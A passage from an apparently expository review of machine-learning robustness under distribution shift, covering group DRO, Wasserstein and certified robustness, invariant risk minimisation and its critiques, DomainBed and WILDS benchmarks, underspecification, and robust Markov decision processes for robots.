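Under standard settings, the network's average accuracy is 97.3%, but it gets two in five images wrong in one group. Group DRO helps somewhat here, but it doesn't help at all on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond hair is rare among the men in the data, and accuracy on the worst group stays at 41.1%.

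Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, which it may memorise. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the maximum over groups is also close to zero. A network that reaches this point through ordinary training is already nearly optimal for group DRO, even if it does badly on new images of waterbirds on land.

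Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, makes the two objectives differ again. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on large weights ten-thousandfold, so neither network could fit all the training images. With ordinary training, accuracy on the small group's training images fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Because the penalty also reduced memorisation, much of group DRO's advantage carried over to the test images.

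Even so, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, while the gap in the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of its training images and $C$ is a constant that they tuned. This gives small groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

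A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from all groups equally often. The researchers tuned each method's settings before measuring worst-group accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is a negation such as "never".

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
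| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, equal sampling gives most of the gain. The remaining gap is 3.4 points, only about twice the standard error, and equal sampling has the higher average accuracy, 95.1% against 93.5%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than ordinary training, apparently because the network concentrates on the rare group at the expense of the others.

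No other choice of fixed weights is sure to do better. Suppose there are only three possible networks, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any weights that add up to 1, its weighted loss is 0.6, while one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and prove that it can't arise when the loss is convex.

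Worst-group accuracy gives no guarantee for a waterbird in a car park, since no mixture of the four groups contains one.

### The cost of moving probability mass

All the sets so far change only how often examples occur, and none allows images that could not have occurred in training. Tibo and colleagues suggest that staying within the original data may be enough when only the way observations are collected changes, but that attacks and substantial shifts call for images outside it.

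The Wasserstein distance allows for new images. It treats a distribution as a pile of probability mass and measures the cheapest way to rearrange it into another. If $c(z, z')$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from $z$ to $z'$, the distance is

$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\,[c(z, z')]$$

where $M$ ranges over all plans that start with $P$ and end with $Q$. Suppose half of a sensor's readings are 0 and half are 1, and after a repair half are 0.1 and half are 1.2. If cost equals distance, the cheapest plan moves 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.2, and costs $0.5\times0.1 + 0.5\times0.2 = 0.15$. The opposite plan would cost 1.05.

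*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) considers every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. For images, it measures each change by the squared distance between colour values and treats a change of label as infinitely large. The radius $\rho$ limits the average change across all images. With $\rho = 0.01$, an attacker could leave 99% of the images alone and move the rest by a squared distance of 1, which the same limit applied to each image separately would not allow.

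Searching over all such distributions directly is hopeless, so Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost. For a data point $z_0$, the attacker's best net result is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \max_z\,\{L(\theta, z) - \gamma\,c(z, z_0)\}$$

By this definition, the loss after a move from $z_0$ to $z$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) + \gamma\,c(z, z_0)$. Averaging over all moves, with an average cost of at most $\rho$, gives

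$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta, z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta; z)]$$

for every price, and the best price makes the two sides equal.

A one-dimensional example shows how tight the bound is. Let every data point be 1, the loss be $z^2$, and shifts be measured by squared distance. With a penalty of $\gamma = 3$ per unit of squared distance, the attacker does best to move each point to 1.5, so $\phi_\gamma$ is $2.25 - 3\times0.25 = 1.5$. The bound is then $3\rho + 1.5$, while the true worst case is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$. Both equal 2.25 at $\rho = 0.25$, which is the squared distance from 1 to 1.5. At $\rho = 0.04$, the bound is 1.62 and the true worst case is 1.44. At $\rho = 1$, they are 4.5 and 4.

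The certificate is valid only if $\phi_\gamma$ is the true maximum, which the projected gradient attack of Mądry and colleagues isn't guaranteed to find. Sinha and colleagues guarantee it by requiring a smooth loss. If the slope of the loss changes slowly enough and the penalty $\gamma$ is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, and simple gradient ascent finds it. Networks with ReLU units have sharp corners and aren't smooth enough, so the researchers use a smooth alternative. A high penalty corresponds to a small radius, which is why the title refers to only "some" robustness.

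On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images at the main setting, and the network kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. When the researchers halved the penalty for changing an image, to defend against larger changes, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images. The method then became a heuristic, as its competitors are, and did worse than them against large attacks.

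The certificate also includes a term to account for developers having only a sample from $P$. This term grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks. They leave it out when they plot their certificates. Computing the bound on the test images avoids the term, but the result then applies only to shifted versions of that test set. Either way, distance is measured in colour values, so adding a blizzard moves an image as far as it did for the pixel ball.

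### Certified accuracy when the colours change

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) replaces pixel distance with the size of a transformation. Its colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values of an image by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance from one image to another is the length of the shortest $\theta$ that turns the first into the second, or infinity if none does. Doubling red and halving green gives a distance of $\sqrt2$, even though it may change every pixel a great deal.

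Their model receives a randomly transformed copy of each image instead of the image itself. Let $\psi(t)$ be an upper bound on the total variation between the random copies of two images at distance $t$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $\psi$ is increasing and concave, and $\epsilon$ is the Wasserstein distance between the original distribution $D$ and the shifted distribution $\tilde D$, then

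$$\big|\text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \tilde D\big| \;\le\; \psi(\epsilon)$$

The proof first pairs images from the two distributions so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. This average is at most $\epsilon$, and both images in a pair have the same label. The chance of a right answer is the probability of an event under the random copies, so it differs between the two images by at most $\psi$ of the distance between them. The proof then averages this bound over the pairs. Because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. The argument uses no property of the network, so the network can be of any size and need not be smooth.

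If the random colour shifts are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\psi(\epsilon) = \mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$, where erf is the error function. At $\epsilon = 1$, accuracy is guaranteed to fall by at most 47 percentage points with $\sigma = 0.8$ and 4 points with $\sigma = 10$. But with $\sigma = 10$, a typical shift multiplies or divides a colour channel by about a thousand, so one colour is usually much stronger than the other two.

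Kumar and colleagues also reduce $\psi$ to zero for some shifts. They keep one randomly chosen colour channel, rescale it and set the others to zero, so a colour shift doesn't change the model's input. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Similarly, rotating all hues by a random angle gives 87.9% for hue shifts. These certificates hold with 99.9% confidence and take about 25 seconds to compute. The method works because it removes the information that might change, and people and networks can recognise most of these objects without it.

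The infinite cost makes the distance infinite and the bound uninformative if even 1% of the new images are not recoloured versions of old ones. The distance is also infinite if the label frequencies change, because some probability mass must then move from one label to another. Kumar and colleagues leave weather, a harder case, to future work because they have no transformation for it with a suitable distance.

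### A shift in one step of the process

Sometimes the developer knows which part of the process is likely to change. Hospitals differ in how readily their doctors order a laboratory test, for instance, even where the patients and the laboratory are alike. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) builds ambiguity sets from such knowledge. It splits the joint distribution into conditional distributions, and the user names those that may shift. If $W$ is the affected variable and $Z$ the variables it depends on, the shifted distribution has the parameter

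$$\eta_\delta(Z) = \eta(Z) + s(Z; \delta)$$

where $\eta(Z)$ describes the original conditional distribution, and the shift function $s$ has a chosen form with a few adjustable numbers $\delta$. The user has to model only the conditionals that shift. For a yes-or-no decision such as ordering a test, $\eta$ can be the log-odds. A constant $s$ then makes doctors everywhere more or less willing to order it, and an $s$ that depends on age allows for a hospital that tests mainly its older patients.

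Suppose doctors order the test for 60% of patients regardless of their condition, and a diagnostic model is wrong for 4% of patients with a test result and 12% of those without. Its average error is 7.2%. If $\delta$ ranges from −1 to 1, the testing rate ranges from 36% to 80%, and the worst-case error is 9.2%, at the lowest rate. The subpopulation bound with $a = 20\%$ would give a worst-case error of 36%. The 9.2% figure depends on nothing else changing, and a less accurate laboratory would invalidate it.

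### How large the set should be

Any of these methods can produce a reassuring number if the set of distributions is small enough. Some earlier work on $f$-divergences shrinks the radius as the training data grow, because it guards only against sampling error. A radius meant to cover a real shift should not shrink with more data, since collecting more daytime photographs does not make nighttime photographs any more similar to them.

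Hu and colleagues advise developers to estimate both terms of their formula by cross-validation (holding back parts of the training data in turn for testing) and to adjust $\delta$ until they like the balance. This determines how much ordinary accuracy to give up, but not how large a shift to expect. Sinha and colleagues set the penalty for shifting the data and then report the radius their network reached, so the need for a single peak limits the radius. Kumar and colleagues plot certified accuracy against $\epsilon$ and leave the choice to the user.

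Translating the radius into something observable helps. In the day-and-night example, a Pearson radius of 0.5 allows the share of night images to rise from 5% to about 20%. To include the site where half the images are taken at night, the radius $\delta$ has to be about 4.3. Few people could guess these radii, but an operator can easily find out how many hours a camera will work in the dark.

For colours, one could photograph the same scenes with the old and new cameras and estimate $\theta$ for each pair of photos. If the cameras differ only in colour balance, the average length of $\theta$ estimates an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

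Records from earlier sites can also justify a range. Suppose the testing rates of 30 hospitals all lie between 36% and 80%, which is the range from $\delta = -1$ to $\delta = 1$ above. If the next hospital is like another random draw from the same population, the chance that its rate falls outside the range of the first 30 is at most 2 in 31, or about 6%. This bound would not apply to a hospital from a different population, such as one in another country with different rules on who pays for the test.

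## Coloured digits and the search for features that stay reliable across environments

Developers can use records from earlier hospitals to set the range of a shift. If they keep each hospital's data separate, a learning method can also compare the hospitals and identify which relations between input and label hold in all of them and which vary. Developers then don't have to choose a perturbation set or a radius, because the training environments serve as examples of the shift. The predictor has to work in all of these environments and in new ones of the same kind.

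Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write this requirement as a worst case over environments:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the risk of predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes environments that supplied no training data. Group DRO takes the maximum only over groups in the training data. Developers usually shuffle data from all sources together, which removes the information the new method needs about where each example came from. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. The cows and camels in the first section showed no such difference, because animal and landscape always matched.

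### Digits with a misleading colour

Colored MNIST is a small artificial test of this idea. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and those from 5 to 9 get the label 1. A program then flips a quarter of the labels at random and colours each digit red or green so that the colour matches the resulting label at a chosen rate.

| Environment | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
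|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Ordinary training pools the two training environments, where colour predicts the correct label for 85% of images. Shape and colour predict different labels for 32.5% of these images, and colour is right on 65% of those. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, and more data of the same kind would not change that. In the test environment, they disagree on 70% of images, and shape is right on 96% of those.

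| Predictor | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The first network evidently memorised some of the flipped labels, because no rule could exceed 85% on fresh images from the training environments. Of the three trained networks, the one trained on grey images has the best test result. A developer who knows that colour is irrelevant can remove it, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is useful mainly when nobody knows which feature is spurious.

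### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. The predictor is invariant if the same $w$ is the best classifier on those features in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that inputs with the same feature value have the same average label in every environment where that value occurs.

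Shape passes this test, since a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 with 75% probability in both training environments. Colour fails, because the corresponding probabilities are 90% and 80%. Shape and colour together fail too. When both point to the label 1, it is correct with a probability of 96.4% in the first environment and 92.3% in the second. A representation that discards everything passes as well, so Arjovsky and colleagues look for the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk:

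$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

This is hard to solve, because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the answer directly and fixes $w$ at the number 1. A penalty then measures whether multiplying all the answers by a slightly different number would lower the risk:

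$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

In an example of the penalty, label, shape and colour each take the value −1 or 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. One predictor outputs 0.7 times the colour, and another outputs 0.5 times the shape.

| Predictor | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Derivative, first | Derivative, second |
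|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The colour predictor should be more confident in the first environment and less confident in the second, so no single scale suits both. Its total risk is still lower than the shape predictor's, 0.51 against 0.75, and its squared derivatives add up to only 0.0098. When these are weighted by $\lambda$ and added to the risk, the shape predictor has the lower total once $\lambda$ is above about 24.5.

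The original experiment used a far larger weight. *Fishr* (2021) lists a $\lambda$ of about 91,257 after a warm-up of 190 steps, among settings found by a random search over 50 trials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. The 66.9% therefore depends on information from the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shift wouldn't have.

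Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with a squared loss and random settings for both methods. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But an IRMv1 network chosen by its results in the training environments would have done worse than always answering zero.

### How many environments are enough

With several spurious features, two environments can be too few. Suppose that for cows, two background features average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with equal noise in both. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both environments, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both. A predictor that uses the sum passes the invariance test and has a lower training risk than one that uses the animal alone. In a new environment where the averages for cows are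 −2 and −1, the sum indicates a camel.

A third training environment with averages of 3 and 3 would rule out the sum and every other combination of these two features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for data in which the observed input is a linear mixture of normally distributed features. If the spurious features have $d_e$ dimensions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when the number of training environments $E$ satisfies

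$$E > d_e$$

The solution found by invariant risk minimization relies on spurious features unless the training environments outnumber those features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so it would just meet this requirement. Photographs may differ in hundreds of ways, and few developers have that many environments.

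For non-linear representations, the same researchers construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$, yet it can be wrong on nearly every input if the spurious correlations reverse in a distant environment. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Still, a low penalty gives no assurance about environments far from the training ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the whole range, ordinary training would be expected to do as well as IRM.

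Kamath and colleagues have a more favourable result for the full definition. Suppose inputs and labels take finitely many values, and one analytic (very smooth) formula gives all their probabilities from a few adjustable parameters. Then almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. Continuity alone is not enough, because a continuous formula can behave differently outside the range of the training data. The developer therefore still has to assume something about how unseen environments relate to the training environments.

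### When the penalty accepts colour

IRMv1 can also fail because its penalty is weaker than the definition. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In their counterexample, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives the squared loss, again halved. "Exact penalty" means IRMv1 with $\lambda$ raised until the derivatives have to be zero.

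| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, exact penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised version relies on colour more than ordinary training does. When shape and colour agree, it outputs 0.956, but the correct average in the first environment is 0.946. When they disagree, it outputs 0.294 in the direction of shape, but the correct average is 0.385. The first output is too high and the second too low, so rescaling both together would not help, and the derivative with respect to scale is zero. The errors cancel in the same way in the second environment. Adding environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time leaves the solution unchanged.

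All three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. In this counterexample they therefore differ only in confidence, which matters if a doctor reads the output as a probability but not if the system only reports a label. When real networks were trained on coloured digits in this setting, the penalised method did about as well as ordinary training.

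Even the full definition can select the wrong predictor. In another of their examples, two predictors are invariant. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive. Exact invariance is also fragile when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, and the exact penalty then allowed only the predictor that always outputs zero.

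Whether invariance can help depends on how the labels arise. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of Colored MNIST in which the shape determines the label, and colour is linked to the label only through the selection of images. The relation between the whole image and the label is then the same in every environment, so a representation that keeps colour still satisfies the definition of invariance. Photographs labelled by people are often like this. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expect ordinary training to do well on such tasks when there is enough data and the environments overlap. In the original Colored MNIST, random label flips make colour informative even to a network that reads every digit perfectly.

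### Asking for most environments

A worst case over every conceivable environment may be too strict, and an average may hide a disaster. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a criterion between the two. If environments are random draws from a population, the risk of a predictor in the next one is a random number. The developer chooses a probability $\alpha$ and minimises the level that this number stays within with probability $\alpha$:

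$$\min_f\; \min\big\{\,t : \Pr_e\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\,\big\}$$

Suppose one diagnostic system has an error of 5% at nine of ten hospitals and 45% at the tenth, while another has an error of 12% at all ten. The first has a lower average error, 9% against 12%, but a higher worst-case error. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the first system is better, with 5% against 12%, but at $\alpha = 0.95$ the second is better, with 12% against 45%. The choice of $\alpha$ determines how rare a bad hospital has to be before the developer disregards it.

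Two training environments give almost no information about rare environments. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so neither the maximum nor any quantile of the two observed error rates favours a classifier that uses shape over one that uses colour. Preferring shape requires an assumption about other environments, and one where colour is right 10% of the time would be surprising in a population that produced the first two.

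Other researchers have changed the invariance condition instead. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) presents a "reciprocal twin" of IRM called MRI. On one variant of Colored MNIST, the test loss was 1.44 for ordinary training, 0.69 for IRMv1, 0.64 for the better version of MRI, and 0.58 for a predictor with the right features built in. A predictor that always gives both labels a probability of 50% also has a loss of 0.69, so IRMv1 avoided colour there but gained nothing from shape. On a second variant, MRI's loss was much lower than IRMv1's, at 0.29 against 0.47 for the better version of IRMv1.

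### Ordinary training on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, later tested it against ordinary training under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They released DomainBed, a program that runs nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. DomainBed holds out one environment at a time for testing and trains on the rest. They trained 45,900 networks for the study.

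Every method has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight $\lambda$, and the right choice depends on the unknown test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three rules. The last uses the test environment and serves only as a reference. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST: ordinary training | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ordinary training | All seven: IRM | All seven: best method |
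|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule. IRM has a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when its settings are chosen using images from the test environment. A network that uses colour scores better on held-back training images, so choosing settings with those images favours the ones IRM is supposed to avoid. Under the third rule, IRM's slight average lead across all seven datasets comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six it averages 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

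The ordinary networks also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on pictures of office and household objects, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that larger networks, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning explain this, and that some competing methods might improve with the same changes. They also doubt that some of the tasks are reasonable, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

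### Tissue slides from a new hospital

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) replace such tasks with shifts that practitioners face. They worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets, and kept only shifts that clearly lower the performance of ordinary models. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to decide whether each image contains tumour tissue. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which earlier work suggests is the main source of variation. The model is trained without images from the test hospital, and images from a further hospital are used to choose its settings.

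| Training method | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

CORAL penalises differences between environments in the averages and correlations of a network's features. Ordinary training reached 93.2% on held-back images from the training hospitals, 22.9 points more than at the new hospital. The two figures come from different images, so part of this gap may arise because the new hospital's images are harder to classify. The differences between the methods are also uncertain because each method's results vary so much from run to run.

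The specialised methods did no better on most of the other datasets. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, IRM scored 15.1 and ordinary training scored 31.0 on a measure that weights rare and common species equally. The exception was a set of online comments, where the training data included every group that mattered in the test. There, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, much as it had helped with waterbirds on land.

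These comparisons used networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet, so they don't show how a much larger pretrained model would fare.

### Equal scores, different models

Variation between training runs is itself a problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term underspecification for cases where models score equally on ordinary test data but differ on stress tests, which probe their behaviour under a particular change. In these cases, the test score doesn't determine which model the developer gets.

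Suppose that in a training set of coloured digits, shape and colour each agree with the label 75% of the time. One network could learn to use only shape and another only colour, and both would score 75% on held-out images. A developer might choose between them based on a chance difference of a few images. In an environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the shape network would still score 75%, but the colour network would score 10%. Swapping red and green in the held-out images would reveal the difference, because it would change all of the colour network's answers and none of the shape network's.

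However, somebody has to think of swapping the colours. If a third network relied on stroke thickness, and thickness also agreed with the label 75% of the time, it would pass the colour test with the same score as the network that uses shape. Testing with different thicknesses would distinguish the two, but the developer would need a reason to run that test. Data from another group of writers could provide that reason if their strokes differ in thickness.

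## Robot tasks with altered scenes and dynamics

A robot's mistakes affect its later inputs, because each movement changes what its camera shows next. If a gripper reaching for a cup closes too far to the left, it pushes the cup away, and the robot then faces a scene that its training data may not contain. By contrast, when a classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph it receives is unchanged.

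Small differences can therefore grow over an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A robot with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right completes about 90% of its episodes. If a shift lowers that chance to 99%, the robot completes about 37%. The drop is smaller if the robot can correct its mistakes.

### Planning for the worst dynamics

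The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the dynamics. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, and its return is the expected sum of rewards

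$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count less.

Developers estimate the dynamics from noisy observations, and Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that the best policy for the estimate can do much worse after even a small change. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$, much like the ambiguity sets for data distributions, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

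$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi,P)$$

Suppose a hospital robot can take two routes to a ward. The short route succeeds 95% of the time under the estimated dynamics but only 60% under the worst dynamics in the set, when the floor is wet. The long route succeeds 90% of the time under the estimated dynamics and 85% under the worst. Ordinary planning picks the short route. Robust planning picks the long one, whose success rate is 5 points lower under the estimated dynamics but 25 points higher under the worst.

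On average, the two routes are equally good if the floor is wet one day in six. The robust criterion does not depend on this frequency, so it favours the long route even if the floor is wet only one day a year.

### Why the worst case can be too pessimistic

Most methods for robust MDPs assume that the dynamics can vary independently in each state, or for each pair of state and action. Researchers call such a set rectangular. With independence across state-action pairs, the worst-case value $V(s)$ of starting in state $s$ satisfies

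$$V(s) = \max_a\; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Each minimum involves only one state and one action, so a computer can start with a guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. For general sets, even finding the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a weaker assumption, independence only between states, that still permits this kind of calculation. Under this assumption, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that random choices would be hard to explain to practitioners if the actions were medical treatments.

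Assuming independence makes the calculation possible by allowing combinations of conditions that cannot occur. Suppose a drone flies to a village and back in a steady wind. A leg with a tailwind succeeds 99% of the time and a leg with a headwind 80%. The drone always has one of each, so it completes the trip 79% of the time. A rectangular set, which treats the legs as independent, also allows a headwind in both directions, which lowers the worst case to 64%. If a van completes the trip 75% of the time, the robust policy is to send the van, although the drone is more reliable in every wind that can occur.

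Goyal and Grand-Clement link the states through shared factors. Every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, and only these vary independently:

$$P_{sa} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{sa}\, w_i$$

Two states that depend on the same factor $w_i$ then change together. The researchers prove that an efficient algorithm can find the best robust policy for such sets. In their experiments, this policy had better returns than the policy for a rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated dynamics. The developer has to know which factors the states share, and not every dependence fits this form.

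### Five places where a shift can begin

These sets cover changes in the dynamics, but a robot can also fail because someone has moved its camera. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate such causes by splitting one step of interaction into five factors. With $o$ for the observation, they write

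$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A shift in a robot task can come from the state, the sensors, the policy, the dynamics or the reward. The state is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, for example if the objects lie in new places. The policy can change without further learning if it runs on a chip that rounds its numbers. A shift may occur between training and use, during use, or both.

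A shift may not be visible in the robot's observations. In one example, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is also mirrored. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so a monitor that compares only these first observations would detect nothing. Once the agent moves, its movements appear mirrored, which can reveal the change.

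Published benchmark results show that the better method for one source of shift can be the worse one for another. Two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, were tested on simulated robot-hand tasks. After large colour changes, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After large camera changes, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. Wibowo and colleagues classify the colour changes as a shift in the initial state and the camera changes as a shift in observation.

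### A score for recovery

Some systems keep learning after a shift, so Wibowo and colleagues also measure how well they recover. Performance is on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be the averages before and after the shift, $Z_{\min}$ the lowest value after it and $Z_{\text{end}}$ the last. Let $\tau$ be the share of the post-shift period that passes before performance recovers to a chosen target. It is 0 if no recovery is necessary and 1 if the system never reaches the target. The shift adaptation score (SAS) is

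$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\tau\,\big(1-(Z_{\text{end}}-Z_{\min})\big)\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}, \qquad Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}})$$

Suppose a robot's success rate averages 95% before a shift and 60% after it, with a low of 30% and a final value of 80%, and the target is 90%. Then $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.70, the denominator is 1.1 and the SAS is 0.68. A second robot that performs identically after the shift but averaged only 60% before it scores 0.63. The robot that lost more performance gets the higher score, so the SAS is hard to interpret without its components. Wibowo and colleagues advise reporting them alongside it.

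They tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes they changed one source, and the agent kept learning. The table shows the average SAS over five runs.

| Source of the shift | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on a different side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
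| Observation | The agent's view shifts by one cell each way | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
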